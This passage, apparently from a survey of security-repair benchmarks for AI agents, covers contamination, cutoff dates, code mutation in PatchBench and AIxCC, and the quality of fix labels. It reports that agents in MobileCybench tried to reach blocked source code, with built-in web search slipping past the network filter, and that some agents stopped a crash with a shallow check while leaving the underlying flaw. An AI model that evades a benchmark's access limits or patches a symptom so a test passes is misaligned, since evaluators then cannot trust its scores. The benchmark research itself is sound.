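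The fixes used as answers for new flaws can also be less reliable, because users and researchers have had less time to find mistakes in them, such as the gap in the plexus-utils fix. While building CVE-Bench, Gatti Pinheiro noticed that some developers' fixes were incomplete or added another flaw. Many fixes came without tests, so he had Claude Sonnet write tests from the advisory, the original code and the fix. Each test failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one, but five rejected valid alternative repairs. Correcting those five raised the models' scores by three to seven percentage points.

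### Comparing older flaws with newer ones

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on flaws from before and after its training cutoff, as Lee and colleagues did on SEC-bench. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the two sets contain different tasks, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

There are also rarely enough new flaws for a reliable comparison. If a model repaired 80% of older flaws and 60% of newer ones, researchers would need about 80 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The kernel exploit benchmark had only three flaws published after a model's cutoff. Several agents attempted those three, producing 16 results in each setting, but these are not 16 independent tests of new flaws. The benchmark's designers warn that a pooled comparison would also mix up the age of a flaw with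 its difficulty and the operating system it affects.

Wu and colleagues note that recent security benchmarks show only limited cutoff effects in detecting flaws, repairing them and writing PoCs. Memorised fixes may matter little, or the groups may have been too small, or the dates may not have separated known fixes from unknown ones.

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, presented at the software engineering conference ASE in 2025, shows how the dates can go wrong. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues tested detection, not repair. They gave five models the Java files as they stood before developers changed them to fix a flaw, and asked which methods (named blocks of code) were vulnerable. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one method that the developers had changed.

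The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. They split 100 flaws in open-source software into 81 with CVE records from before 2023 and 19 with records from 2023 onwards. They also tested the models on 35 flaws from Teamscale, a program for checking software quality whose code and security reports are not public.

| Model | Stated cutoff | F1, before 2023 | F1, 2023 onwards | F1, all open source | F1, closed source |
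|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Every model did worse on the newer open-source flaws, by an average of 13 points, but the fall in F1 was statistically significant only for o3-mini. Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive and suggest that the vulnerable code may have been in the training data before anyone reported the flaws. Seeing that code could help a model find a flaw, but would not show how the developers later fixed it.

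A more basic problem with the split is that 18 of the 19 newer flaws have CVE records from 2023, before the cutoffs of both Claude models. The other three models could have seen the records from most of that year. The models may therefore have learned about most of the newer flaws, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well a freeze by date works.

F1 was about 20 points lower on average on the closed-source code. This fall is larger and more consistent, and using private code avoids relying on a cutoff. But all 35 closed-source flaws came from one system, which may be unusually difficult. Access control flaws also made up more of the closed-source set (71%) than the open-source one (46%). Compared with its results on open-source code, GPT-4o did much worse on the closed-source access control flaws but slightly better on the injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's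 input as code or commands. There were only ten closed-source injection flaws, so the improvement may be chance. Dozono and colleagues treat the work as a case study and don't generalise from it to other closed-source software.

### Cutoffs and lookups in MobileCybench

Zhang and colleagues checked what their agents could have learned in training and what the agents looked up during the run. In their benchmark, agents attack 13 Android apps, and hidden checks show whether an attack broke a security rule. The benchmark doesn't test repair, but advisories and public code can help an attacker much as they help a repair system.

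The researchers plotted the publication dates of public CVEs in these apps against the models' training cutoffs. The stated cutoffs are February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and May 2026 for Claude Opus 5. The developer of GLM-5.2 publishes no cutoff, so the researchers used July 2026, when they ran the tests, as the latest possible date. This is cautious, but it means no flaw public by the time of the tests can count as new to GLM-5.2. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a company can change a model without changing its name, so they don't treat even a stated cutoff as an experimental control.

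One case shows why holding software at an old version is not enough. The benchmark uses a July 2022 version of the file-storage server ownCloud. In November 2023, ownCloud's developers disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass the login check. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cutoff is more than two years after that disclosure, exploited the flaw. The model could have learned about it in training or read about it during the run.

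The researchers searched the logs of successful attacks for lookups. They had logs for only 114 of the 124 successful runs, so the counts may be too low. Agents tried to open web pages in 28 runs and succeeded in 13. In four runs, all with an open network, they opened a public advisory or CVE page, each time for the 2023 ownCloud flaw.

In another setting, the agents had only the app and restricted network access. They tried to reach public source code in 15 of the 61 successful runs, and the network filter blocked every attempt. But the models' built-in web search doesn't pass through that filter, so the researchers had to look for its use in the logs. A repair benchmark that blocks the agent's own connections could still leave built-in web search open.

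Because agents can look things up, Zhang and colleagues consider the date of public disclosure as well as the training cutoff when judging what an agent could have used. The risk of lookups will be greater if someone repeats the 1Password study or CVE-Bench later with an open network, because more articles about the fixes will be online.

### When the answer is a vendor release

Many security repairs involve little or no new code. If a project depends on a vulnerable library, its developers can often install a release in which the library's developers have fixed the flaw. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of repair with 307 upgrades in 43 Java, JavaScript and Python projects. Most of the researchers work for Snyk, which sells a scanner for vulnerable libraries and an agent that upgrades them.

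Each task begins with a Snyk scan, which lists the flaws and recommends a version that fixes them. After the agent finishes, the researchers check that the libraries install, a new scan no longer finds the targeted flaws, the project builds, and every test that passed before still passes. Installing the recommended version alone passed 46.9% of the tasks, and it often failed because other parts of the project also needed changes. Claude Code passed 59.6% on its own and 77.5% with Snyk's scan, and Snyk's agent passed 90.2%. All three agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5.

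In this kind of task, the agent is supposed to find the published fix, so a freeze set before the vendor's release would make the task impossible. The project's own later upgrade could leak, including any changes its developers made to work with the new library. To prevent this, Pasiunaite and colleagues removed each project's version history and blocked GitHub. But about 25 of the projects are themselves published libraries, and their later releases are still available from package registries. An agent could download one and copy the changes. The researchers can't check whether Claude Code did this because they didn't keep its logs.

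They fixed each project at one commit and specified the software environment for the tests. For one group of candidate projects, they used the last commit before 21 May 2022, but this froze only the projects' code. The agents could install library releases from October 2026, and the scanner used Snyk's vulnerability database from that month. Forty of the 43 commits predate the model's June 2026 training cutoff, so the model may have learned some of the later upgrades.

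Without a freeze, two answers changed within days. The researchers finished scanning for the agents on 5 October and tested the recommended versions without an agent on 8 October. Between those dates, CVE-2026-76183, a serious flaw in a library for the web server Tomcat, was published. The recommended version for two upgrades in one project changed from 10.1.59 to 10.1.60, the first release that fixed it.

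An agent that chose 10.1.59 on 5 October followed the best advice available. Its patch would still pass against the flaws listed in that day's scan, because the benchmark doesn't count flaws found later. If researchers reran the scan and added the new flaw to the task, the same patch would fail. Pasiunaite and colleagues recommend comparing runs from different days only on tasks with the same recommended upgrade, and scoring each run against its own first scan.

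A new release can affect the results even without a new advisory. Some projects accept a range of library versions, so the installer may choose a release that did not exist when the researchers prepared the task. In one case, Snyk's agent specified a range for a scheduling library. The installer then brought in a new major version of a database driver, and the upgrade failed.

To freeze such a benchmark on a given date, designers would need to save both the vulnerability database and the package releases available that day. A package mirror that keeps vulnerable and patched versions, like the one in *X.js* (2026), could preserve the releases, but the designers would also have to hide any later ones. If they froze the benchmark on 5 October, 10.1.59 would remain the recommended version for the two Tomcat upgrades whenever the test was run. That version is vulnerable to the flaw published that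 week, so the frozen label would record the best advice on that date, not a version that is safe to install now.

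## PatchBench and AIxCC, where the published fix no longer solves the task

Choosing flaws by date leaves few tasks, and the number shrinks with each new model that has a later training cutoff. Some designers instead change the task so that the published fix no longer solves it. They either write a new flaw into a real project or alter the code around an old one. A model that can reproduce the published fix then still has to write a different one.

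### The flaws written for AIxCC

In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final of August 2025, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours on code from 24 open-source projects. The scored tasks contained 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java.

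Experts wrote most of these flaws by hand so that no model could have learned the fixes in training. A few were real flaws that the organisers found while preparing the tasks. The organisers also kept competitors from looking up fixes. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, competitors could use the internet during the rounds only to reach approved models and the resources they needed to build their systems.

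Writing flaws this way takes a lot of expert work. An expert has to know a project well enough to break it believably, write an input that triggers the flaw, and make sure the flaw can be repaired without breaking anything else. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the Maryland researchers behind PatchBench say how much this costs, but Zhang and colleagues do report what it took to test two repair agents on the 63 flaws after the competition. The models cost $222 and $120, and judging the patches took a person-week for each agent. The organisers are also publishing the flaws, so later models can learn the repairs and the next competition will need new flaws.

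A new flaw can still have a familiar fix. The experts based most of their new flaws on past ones, and many needed only a textbook fix, such as adding a missing bounds check. At least three were backdoors that an agent only had to delete. Unlike real flaws, these were labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking contests.

The follow-up test also shows that even an older model can pass automatic checks on most of a set of flaws without a published fix to remember. One of the two agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training cutoff of October 2024 came before the final. Its patches passed every automatic check for 57 of the 63 flaws, or 90%, although the experts accepted only 31 of them as correct. The same model scored 34.0% on the original SEC-bench tasks, whose fixes had been public for years. The two results are not directly comparable, because the AIxCC agent had up to nine attempts at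 each flaw, and many of the SEC-bench failures were badly formatted patches.

### How PatchBench reuses old flaws

PatchBench's designers wanted similar protection without writing each flaw from scratch. They built 213 tasks from old C and C++ flaws in 32 projects. The flaws come from the collection described in *ARVO* (2026), which supplies a PoC and the developers' fix for each one.

They first select flaws whose fix lies off the crash stack, the list of functions active when the program crashes. A flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, shows why. The compiler used the wrong limit when deciding whether to pack a call's arguments into a list, and the program crashed later, when a different component tried to read a list that wasn't there. The developers corrected the limit, but an agent working on SEC-bench added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped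 the PoC but left the compiler's mistake in place.

To measure how far the fix is from the crash, the designers run the PoC and record two sets of functions. One set, P, contains the functions active when the program first reaches the code that the developers repaired. The other, C, contains those active at the crash. The overlap is the number of functions in both sets divided by the number of distinct functions in the two combined:

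overlap = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

The designers keep a flaw only if the overlap is at most 0.5 and none of the repaired functions is on the crash stack.

Next, they transplant the flaw into a newer version of the same project by reversing the developers' fix. A newer version is suitable if it compiles with this change, the PoC causes the same sanitizer error, and the developers' fix still stops it. To find the newest suitable version, they test one halfway through the project's later history, then move to the newer half if it works and the older half if it doesn't. They repeat this until they run out of newer candidates. This is fast but can miss the newest suitable version. For example, if the halfway version fails because of a temporary build problem, the search moves to older code and never tries the newer versions.

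Researchers were moving old flaws into newer code before language-model agents existed. The designers of Magma, a benchmark for fuzzers (programs that look for crashes by trying unusual inputs), originally moved 118 flaws into seven projects by hand. *ARVO* followed Magma's approach and automated it, but looked for one version of each project that could hold as many of that project's flaws as possible. Most of its attempts on the network library nDPI failed. PatchBench's designers choose a version for each flaw separately, which should make a suitable version easier to find.

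The designers only choose versions where the published fix still works after the transplant, so they then mutate the code, rewriting it without changing what it does. They rename variables, change the form of loops, swap blocks of code and the two sides of comparisons, and insert confusing but harmless code. They make these changes both to the lines that the developers repaired and to the code around them. A second tool makes a larger change, such as moving a condition into a new function. If a rewrite breaks the program, the designers repair it by hand.

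Finally, they write the reference fix by hand, starting from the developers' fix, and keep only tasks that have a working fuzzer and a usable set of project tests.

### A small example of transplant and mutation

In this invented example, an image library keeps colours in a table with 64 slots. The function `read_count` reads how many colours the file contains, and `fill_table` copies that many into the table. In 2019, someone found that a file claiming to have 500 colours overflowed the table. The developers added a limit:

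```c
int read_count(FILE *f) {
    int n = read_int(f);
    if (n > 64) return -1;   /* the published fix */
    return n;
}
```

When the program reaches the repaired code, the active functions are `main`, `load_image` and `read_count`. When it crashes, they are `main`, `load_image` and `fill_table`. Two of the four distinct functions appear in both sets, so the overlap is 0.5 and the flaw barely qualifies.

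By 2026 the function has gained an option to log the number of colours. The designers delete the 2019 check from this version and confirm that the old file crashes the program again. They also confirm that restoring the check stops the crash. Then they rename `n` and swap the two sides of a comparison:

```c
int read_count(FILE *f, int log) {
    int total = read_int(f);
    if (0 != log) print_count(total);
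    return total;
}
```

The reference fix is now `if (total > 64) return -1;`. If a model writes the 2019 line from memory, the program won't compile, because it no longer has a variable called `n`.

But a model that remembers the idea of the fix only has to change one name. PatchBench's agents can compile the program and run the PoC, so an agent that tries the old line will see the error and can correct it. The model may also remember the library's current code, which still contains the check. Mutation is therefore much more reliable at preventing word-for-word copying than at preventing a model from using what it remembers. The real tasks have more rewrites than this example, but *PatchBench* doesn't report a test of how easily a model that knows the published fix can adapt it.

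### What was wrong with the developers' fixes

The Maryland researchers read the developers' fixes to prepare their own. Some fixes repaired the flaw but also contained unrelated changes, which the researchers removed. Less often, a fix did not repair the underlying flaw at all, and they dropped the task.

One of the dropped fixes was for the graphics library Skia. ARVO listed a commit as the repair for a flaw that made the program write past the end of a block of memory. The commit changed the size of a data type, which altered how the fuzzing program interpreted its input, so the old PoC no longer triggered the flaw. The faulty code was still there. A benchmark that only ran the PoC before and after the commit would have accepted the commit as a correct answer.

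*PatchBench* gives no count of either fault, so it doesn't show how common they are in ARVO. It also doesn't report how many people checked each fix or how often they agreed. That matters because the benchmark's stricter scoring relies on these edited fixes.

### Did memorised fixes raise the SEC-bench score?

The researchers ran 11 agents on PatchBench with web tools disabled. The table shows how often each agent stopped the original PoC, which is the only test SEC-bench applies. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are the top three systems from the AIxCC final, rerun with newer models.

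| Agent | Model | Original PoC stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 96.2% |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% |
| Atlantis | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% |
| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% |
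| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% |

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.3% on SEC-bench and 97.2% here, but the share of its patches that closely matched the reference fix fell from 22% to zero. If Codex had depended on memorised fixes, its score should have fallen too. For example, if all 66 of its close matches on SEC-bench came from memory, and it would have failed half of those tasks otherwise, its score without memory would have been about 86%. The simplest explanation is that memorised fixes added little to its SEC-bench score.

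However, the two benchmarks contain different flaws. PatchBench's are harder to repair properly, but it may be no harder to stop their crashes with a check at the crash point, which an agent can add without remembering the published fix. If PatchBench's PoCs happen to be easier to stop, that could hide a drop in performance caused by not remembering the fixes. *PatchBench* also gives a SEC-bench pass rate only for Codex. A weaker agent that can't stop nearly every crash might depend more on memory.

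Remembering a published fix might also help a model more under stricter scoring, because the fix usually repairs the cause of the crash and could pass tests that a quick check added at the crash point would fail. On PatchBench, the three leading agents pass the stricter tests on 57% to 59% of tasks. Nobody has published the same measurement for SEC-bench, so we can't tell whether these agents would have done better with the original flaws.

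A direct test would give the same agents the same 213 flaws in their original form. *PatchBench* reports no such comparison, although it would be fairly cheap. Running all 11 agents cost about $6,500, or $2.77 per attempt. At that average, running three of them on the original flaws would cost about $1,800. A further run with the flaws transplanted but not mutated would separate the effect of transplanting from the effect of mutation.

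### ZeroDayBench and other injected flaws

ZeroDayBench tests repair with flaws that its designers injected into real projects. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CWE-bench* as 22 tasks in six programming languages, with five levels of information for the agent. They identified its 15 weakness types from the CVE records of the source flaws, so the injected flaws seem to be based on known ones. A model may therefore know how developers fixed the original flaw, even if it has never seen a fix for the code in the task.

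ZeroDayBench has only 22 tasks, so its scores are imprecise. If a system repaired 11 of the 22 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate would run from about 31% to 69%. PatchBench has almost ten times as many tasks, but it leaves each flaw in the project where it first occurred, which makes the flaw easier for a model to recognise.

CWE-bench, which the company Collinear AI released in November 2026, has 250 tasks. Each starts with an open-source project that has a known flaw, and the designers inject new ones. The agent must find and repair them without being told what they are or how many there are. The designers check for every task that the scoring program rejects remembered answers, such as the project's own published fix. They also keep 150 tasks private. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, repaired the flaws in 67.2% of attempts on the public tasks and 67.0%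 on the private ones.

Models should score similarly on both sets at release, when none could have trained on either. The comparison will be more useful with later models. If a later model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, and earlier models did not, it has probably learned some of the public answers.

Even the private tasks may have a public answer, because when someone injects a flaw into an open-source project, the clean code is usually still online. *CyberForge* (2026) describes a method for producing flaws to train agents on. In one of its two procedures, an agent weakens an existing security check with a single small edit. Restoring the original line repairs the flaw, and a model that remembers the project could do this without having seen a security fix for it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cut off the network so that their agents can't download the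 clean code, but a model may still remember it. Mutating the code after injecting the flaw would make such a repair harder to copy.

### Is altered code simply harder to repair?

A model may do worse on altered code because it can no longer recall the fix, or because the alterations make the code confusing. Some of PatchBench's alterations produce code that programmers would rarely write, and it has no control group to separate the two effects.

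Studies of ordinary bugs come closer to doing so. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used only changes that human raters had judged natural, such as replacing names with synonyms or turning one kind of loop into another. They altered bugs from the older set Defects4J and from GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from 2023, and prompted each model ten times with both versions of every bug. The table shows how often the prompts produced a patch that passed the tests.

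| Model | Older bugs, original | Older bugs, altered | 2023 bugs, original | 2023 bugs, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |

If the alterations were confusing in themselves, they should have lowered the scores on both sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did worse only on the older bugs, which suggests that they had been relying partly on memory. But the 2023 results cover only 37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o mini. Those bugs also may not have been new to the models. De Koning and colleagues put Claude's cutoff at about November 2023, and Zhang and colleagues put it at October 2024, both later than all of the bugs.

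The way the bugs were chosen also exaggerates the drop, because a bug counted only if the model had repaired the original version at least once in ten prompts. If a model has a 10% chance of repairing a certain kind of bug, altered or not, then among the bugs it repairs at least once, it will average about 15% on the original version but still 10% on the altered one. This makes little difference for Claude, which repaired most of the counted bugs easily, but it could explain much of the drop for StarCoder2, the weakest of the seven models, which fell from 13.9% to 6.1%.

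De Koning and colleagues also compared the drop with how familiar the original code was to each of four open models, using the probability measure from Ramos and colleagues. The drop was largest for the most familiar code, as expected if memory was helping. But for three of the four models, it grew again for the least familiar code. Memory is unlikely to explain that increase, so the alterations probably make some code harder to repair.

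Designers could measure this extra difficulty by making the same alterations to flaws newer than a model's training cutoff, as Chen and colleagues did with 110 ordinary software tasks. They could also separate neutral rewrites from edits meant to mislead, as *RustMizan* (2026) does in testing whether agents can find flaws in Rust code. A drop in scores after neutral rewrites alone would be better evidence that a model had relied on memory.

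Altered code can also be used to compare repair systems without measuring memory. *CausalRepair* (2026) tests a system for ordinary Java bugs on an altered version of Defects4J. The system repaired 289 bugs, while the DeepSeek model it was compared with repaired 97 on its own. Direct copying is unlikely to explain such a large lead. The paper also notes that the altered set came out after the model's training cutoff, but this gives only limited protection because the original bugs and their fixes are much older.

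Studies of artificial security flaws have produced conflicting results. Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, tested 14 older models on 15 real Java flaws and 41 artificial variants. Between them, the models repaired 8 of the real flaws (53%) but only 10 of the variants (24%). The paper suggests that the models have trouble generalising beyond flaws they have already encountered.

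However, 17 of the 41 variants come from two of the real flaws, and no model repaired any of them. Without those 17, the models repaired 10 of 24 variants, or 42%, which is much closer to the result for real flaws. The flaws in the variants may also be harder to spot, because earlier researchers made them by changing the repaired code just enough to bring the flaw back. In one case, the original code had no check on a file path, so the developers added one. The variant keeps the check but applies it to the wrong variable, and a model can easily assume that code with a security check is safe.

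In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (2021), artificial flaws were easier to repair than real ones. Models repaired all seven hand-written programs, but only 8 of 12 real projects with known flaws. About 28% of their patches worked on the hand-written programs, compared with 5% on the real projects. The real flaws had public fixes, but they were also in larger and more complicated code, and the models did best when a repair was short and needed little context.

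## VulSpot and the ranking of fix labels by confidence

PatchBench's designers read the developers' fixes and wrote each reference fix by hand. That is practical for 213 tasks but not for thousands, so larger collections take their fix labels from public records, which vary a lot in quality. Designers can keep only the labels they trust most, or they can keep the doubtful ones too and record how good the evidence is for each label, as the dataset VulSpot does.

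### Where remedy labels come from

A project's own advisory is usually the best starting point, because the maintainers know what they changed. It normally gives a fixed version, and sometimes a workaround or a link to the fix commit. But the version may be wrong or the fix incomplete, and *X.js* reports 94 advisories whose PoC still works on the version listed as patched. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,774 GitHub-reviewed advisories, warns that the commits they link to may be tests, release commits or backports (copies of a fix made for older releases).

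Public databases gather such links from many projects. The largest is the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which tags some links "Patch". In *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled several sources and checked by hand whether each commit fixed the flaw.

| Where the commit came from | Commits checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
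| NVD code link tagged "Patch" | 402 | 97.3% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 440 | 92.5% |
| Snyk | 442 | 87.7% |
| OSV | 296 | 86.4% |
| Ubuntu's security notices | 401 | 85.8% |
| NVD code link without the tag | 361 | 83.9% |
| Other web pages reached from an NVD record | 652 | 82.4% |
| Search of the project's history | 322 | 73.0% |

The samples are too small to rank Snyk, OSV and Ubuntu, but the gap between a tagged link and a search result is large. The annotators compared each commit's code, message and date with the description of the flaw. They did not run a PoC, so a "correct" commit is the right one but may still be an incomplete fix.

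Most links without the tag also lead to the right commit, and the few that fail tend to lead to a bug report, a release page or the project's home page. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) reports that many "fixed" commits in OSV are catch-all release commits that contain every change in a new version. Searching the commit history can miss fixes because developers sometimes write deliberately vague commit messages to avoid alerting attackers.

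Agreement between databases is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 18,985 flaws for which Nguyen and colleagues found a commit in outside databases, 14,375 also had a commit through the NVD's links. But OSV combines records from other databases, and GitHub imports records from the NVD, so one of two matching entries may be a copy of the other. The withdrawn advisory that paired xz with a flaw in Go's standard library shows how long a wrong pairing can stay in circulation.

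The best-performing label in the table may also become rarer. In April 2026 the NVD stopped trying to analyse every flaw. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that NVD staff added details to nearly 42,000 CVE records in 2025 and still fell behind. They now give priority to the riskiest flaws and mark the rest "Not Scheduled". Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many links are untagged because nobody at the NVD has analysed them yet. If so, there will be more untagged links.

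### Flaws with no usable label

For most flaws, none of these sources gives a fix commit. Nguyen and colleagues combined them all and could match only 11.3% of 235,341 NVD records to a fix commit. Many of the unmatched records concern commercial products whose code is not public.

Coverage is much better among advisories that GitHub has reviewed. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the 3,688 such advisories published in 2025 and found a linkable fix commit for 2,231 of them (60.5%). They were building a benchmark for code review, not repair, and kept only the 237 that involved access control flaws in web software. Of these, 44 were usable after further checks.

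Users often propose remedies when the databases offer none. In *Fixing Outside the Box*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 21,187 closed GitHub discussions of security problems, where people suggested upgrading, changing settings, switching to another library or avoiding the vulnerable function. The discussions covered 3,044 CVEs. For 54.85% of those CVEs, the descriptions in the NVD, GitHub's database and OSV contained no suggestion for fixing the flaw.

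That figure covers only the descriptions. A record with no advice in its description may still link to a fix commit or list a fixed version in another field, so a benchmark designer could use some of these flaws. The sample also isn't typical of all CVEs, because every CVE in it had come up in a discussion on a popular project's page. This partly explains why 93% of the discussions offered a practical remedy for the flaws whose descriptions gave none.

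Remedies suggested by the community are risky to use as reference fixes. Of the 1,486 proposals that people rejected with a stated reason, 329 (22%) did not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also read discussions that were reopened or continued long after they had been closed. In 578 cases the earlier remedy had been incomplete, and more than three-quarters of those remedies involved changing settings or re-initialising the software. A workaround may also stop an attack by switching off the vulnerable feature, and a repair system that did the same would fail the project's tests.

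### MoreFixes scores each candidate commit

An earlier method, used in *MoreFixes* (Akhoundali, Nouri and colleagues, 2024), ranked uncertain labels by scoring each candidate commit with Prospector, a tool that searches a project's history for the commit that fixed a given CVE. Prospector adds 64 points if the commit message contains the CVE number, 32 if the message cites a bug report that contains the number, 8 if the commit changes a file that the advisory mentions, and 2 if the message cites any bug report.

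Under these rules, a commit scores 64 + 8 = 72 if its message contains the CVE number and it changes a file named in the advisory. If the message only cites a bug report containing the number, the same change scores 32 + 8 + 2 = 42. Prospector has other rules that could add to either total.

To choose a minimum score, two of the researchers judged 712 CVE-commit pairs without seeing the scores. The table shows their estimates for commits found by searching.

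| Minimum score | CVEs left | Commits related to the CVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42,581 | 11.5% |
| 35 | 13,872 | 87.1% |
| 65 | 12,011 | 95.9% |
| 110 | 3,030 | 100% |

They chose a minimum score of 65, one point more than a commit gets for the CVE number alone. Raising the minimum to 110 would have removed three-quarters of the remaining CVEs to gain about four percentage points. They kept the lower-scoring candidates in the database so that other researchers could set their own minimum.

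Nguyen and colleagues used Prospector with almost the same minimum, 60, and got only 73.0%. They tested it on flaws without a tagged link, which are harder to match, and changed some of its rules. They also applied a stricter standard, requiring that a commit's code plausibly remove the flaw and that its date fit the affected versions, whereas Akhoundali and colleagues judged whether the commit was related to the CVE.

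Akhoundali and colleagues also added commits linked directly from CVE records and treated them all as correct, which brought their estimate for the whole dataset to 97.8%. The error rate for untagged links in the NVD suggests this estimate is too high.

### VulSpot's three tiers

*Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) describes VulSpot, a dataset for training and testing programs that detect flaws. It covers flaws published up to October 2026 and adds new ones every month. Because the dataset is meant for detection, its labels show which functions were vulnerable, not which repairs are correct. But it pairs each vulnerable function with its post-fix version where one exists, and the paper suggests using 14,891 of these C and C++ pairs to study repair.

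VulSpot began with 404,454 CVE records and followed only links with the NVD's "Patch" tag, which led to commits for 30,773 CVEs. It dropped commits that changed more than 300 files. When a Linux kernel CVE listed copies of one fix for different releases, VulSpot kept only the main copy. It dropped most other CVEs with more than one commit.

A commit often mixes a fix with other edits. Older datasets usually labelled a function as vulnerable if such a commit changed it, and audits found that only 25% of these labels were correct in Big-Vul, 52% in CVEfixes and 60% in DiverseVul. VulSpot labels a function as vulnerable only if it meets one of the rules below.

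| Tier | Rule | Share in C and C++ | Share in all 21 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The commit changes no other function, or the CVE description names this one | 81% | 61% |
| Medium | The commit changes several files, and this is the only function it changes in its file | 17% | 36% |
| Low | The commit changes several functions in the file, and its message names this one | 3% | 3% |

Other functions get no vulnerable label if they were changed along with several more in the same file, and neither does anything in a test file. These rules keep out many unrelated edits, but they can't separate edits within a function. If developers fixed a flaw and tidied some variable names in the same function, the fixed version includes both changes. A designer who wanted a reference fix would still have to trim the unrelated edits by hand, as Wei and colleagues did for PATCHEVAL.

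VulSpot also has a "clean" flag, which combines several warnings. The flag is false for every low-tier label, for a vulnerable function whose "fix" changed only comments, and for identical copies of a function that have conflicting labels. Such conflicts typically happen because developers later reverted a fix or someone copied the vulnerable code elsewhere.

The remaining warning matters most for repair. The flag is false when developers changed a fixed function again to fix a later CVE. This applies to 9% of the fixed versions in the C and C++ pairs, or roughly 1,300 functions. The later CVE may describe a separate flaw, so this doesn't prove that the earlier fix was incomplete, but it gives benchmark designers a short list of reference fixes to retest.

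### How accurate are the tiers?

Ouchebara and Dupont have not measured how many labels in each tier are correct, and list a manual audit of each tier as future work. The closest evidence comes from PrimeVul, an earlier dataset that kept a function only if it was the only one changed in its commit or the CVE description named it. VulSpot's high tier uses essentially the same rules. Audits found 86% to 92% of PrimeVul's labels correct, but the rules may perform differently on VulSpot, because three-quarters of its vulnerable C and C++ functions come from the Linux kernel, and most of those postdate PrimeVul. No comparable figure exists for the medium tier, which supplies more than a third of the labels across all languages.

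The tiers rank the evidence that connects one function in a commit to the flaw. They don't measure how reliable the source is, because every commit in VulSpot comes from the same kind of NVD link. A function can be in the high tier even when the link points to the wrong commit, or when the commit repairs only part of the flaw. Ouchebara and Dupont acknowledge the second problem.

### VulContextBench rejects most of its inherited labels

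An audit by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VULCONTEXTBENCH*, shows how much can go wrong when one label depends on another. Their benchmark tests whether agents can find the code that explains why a commit introduced a flaw, so they needed to know which commit introduced each flaw. They collected 307 candidates, some from six existing datasets and the rest from their own search of recent OSV advisories.

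Researchers usually find such a commit by starting from the fix. A program takes the lines that the fix changed and looks up which earlier commit last edited them. Li and colleagues checked each result against the project's history and kept it only if it met four conditions:

1. The flaw has a CVE, and a fix commit removes it.
2. The lines changed by the fix trace back to this commit, and the vulnerable behaviour did not exist before it.
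3. The commit really changed the vulnerable code, and did not just reformat it, move it, import it with a whole project or make an earlier, incomplete fix.
4. An attacker could reach the flaw in that version of the software.

The audit passed only 111 candidates and rejected 196 (63.8%), even though people had already checked the labels in some of the older datasets. The most common mistake was blaming the flaw on the last commit to edit a line. The path flaw in plexus-utils would probably cause this mistake, because the line that developers corrected after nine years came from their own incomplete fix in 2016.

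Three of the four conditions concern the commit that introduced the flaw, and the last one excludes some commits that did introduce faulty code but were not yet open to attack, so the 63.8% figure is not the share of fix labels that are wrong. The audit is relevant to repair benchmarks mainly because of how the tracing works. If a fix commit also contains unrelated edits, the program traces those lines too, so a small fault in the fix label may lead it to label a commit that had nothing to do with the flaw as the one that introduced it.

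### One flaw with five remedies

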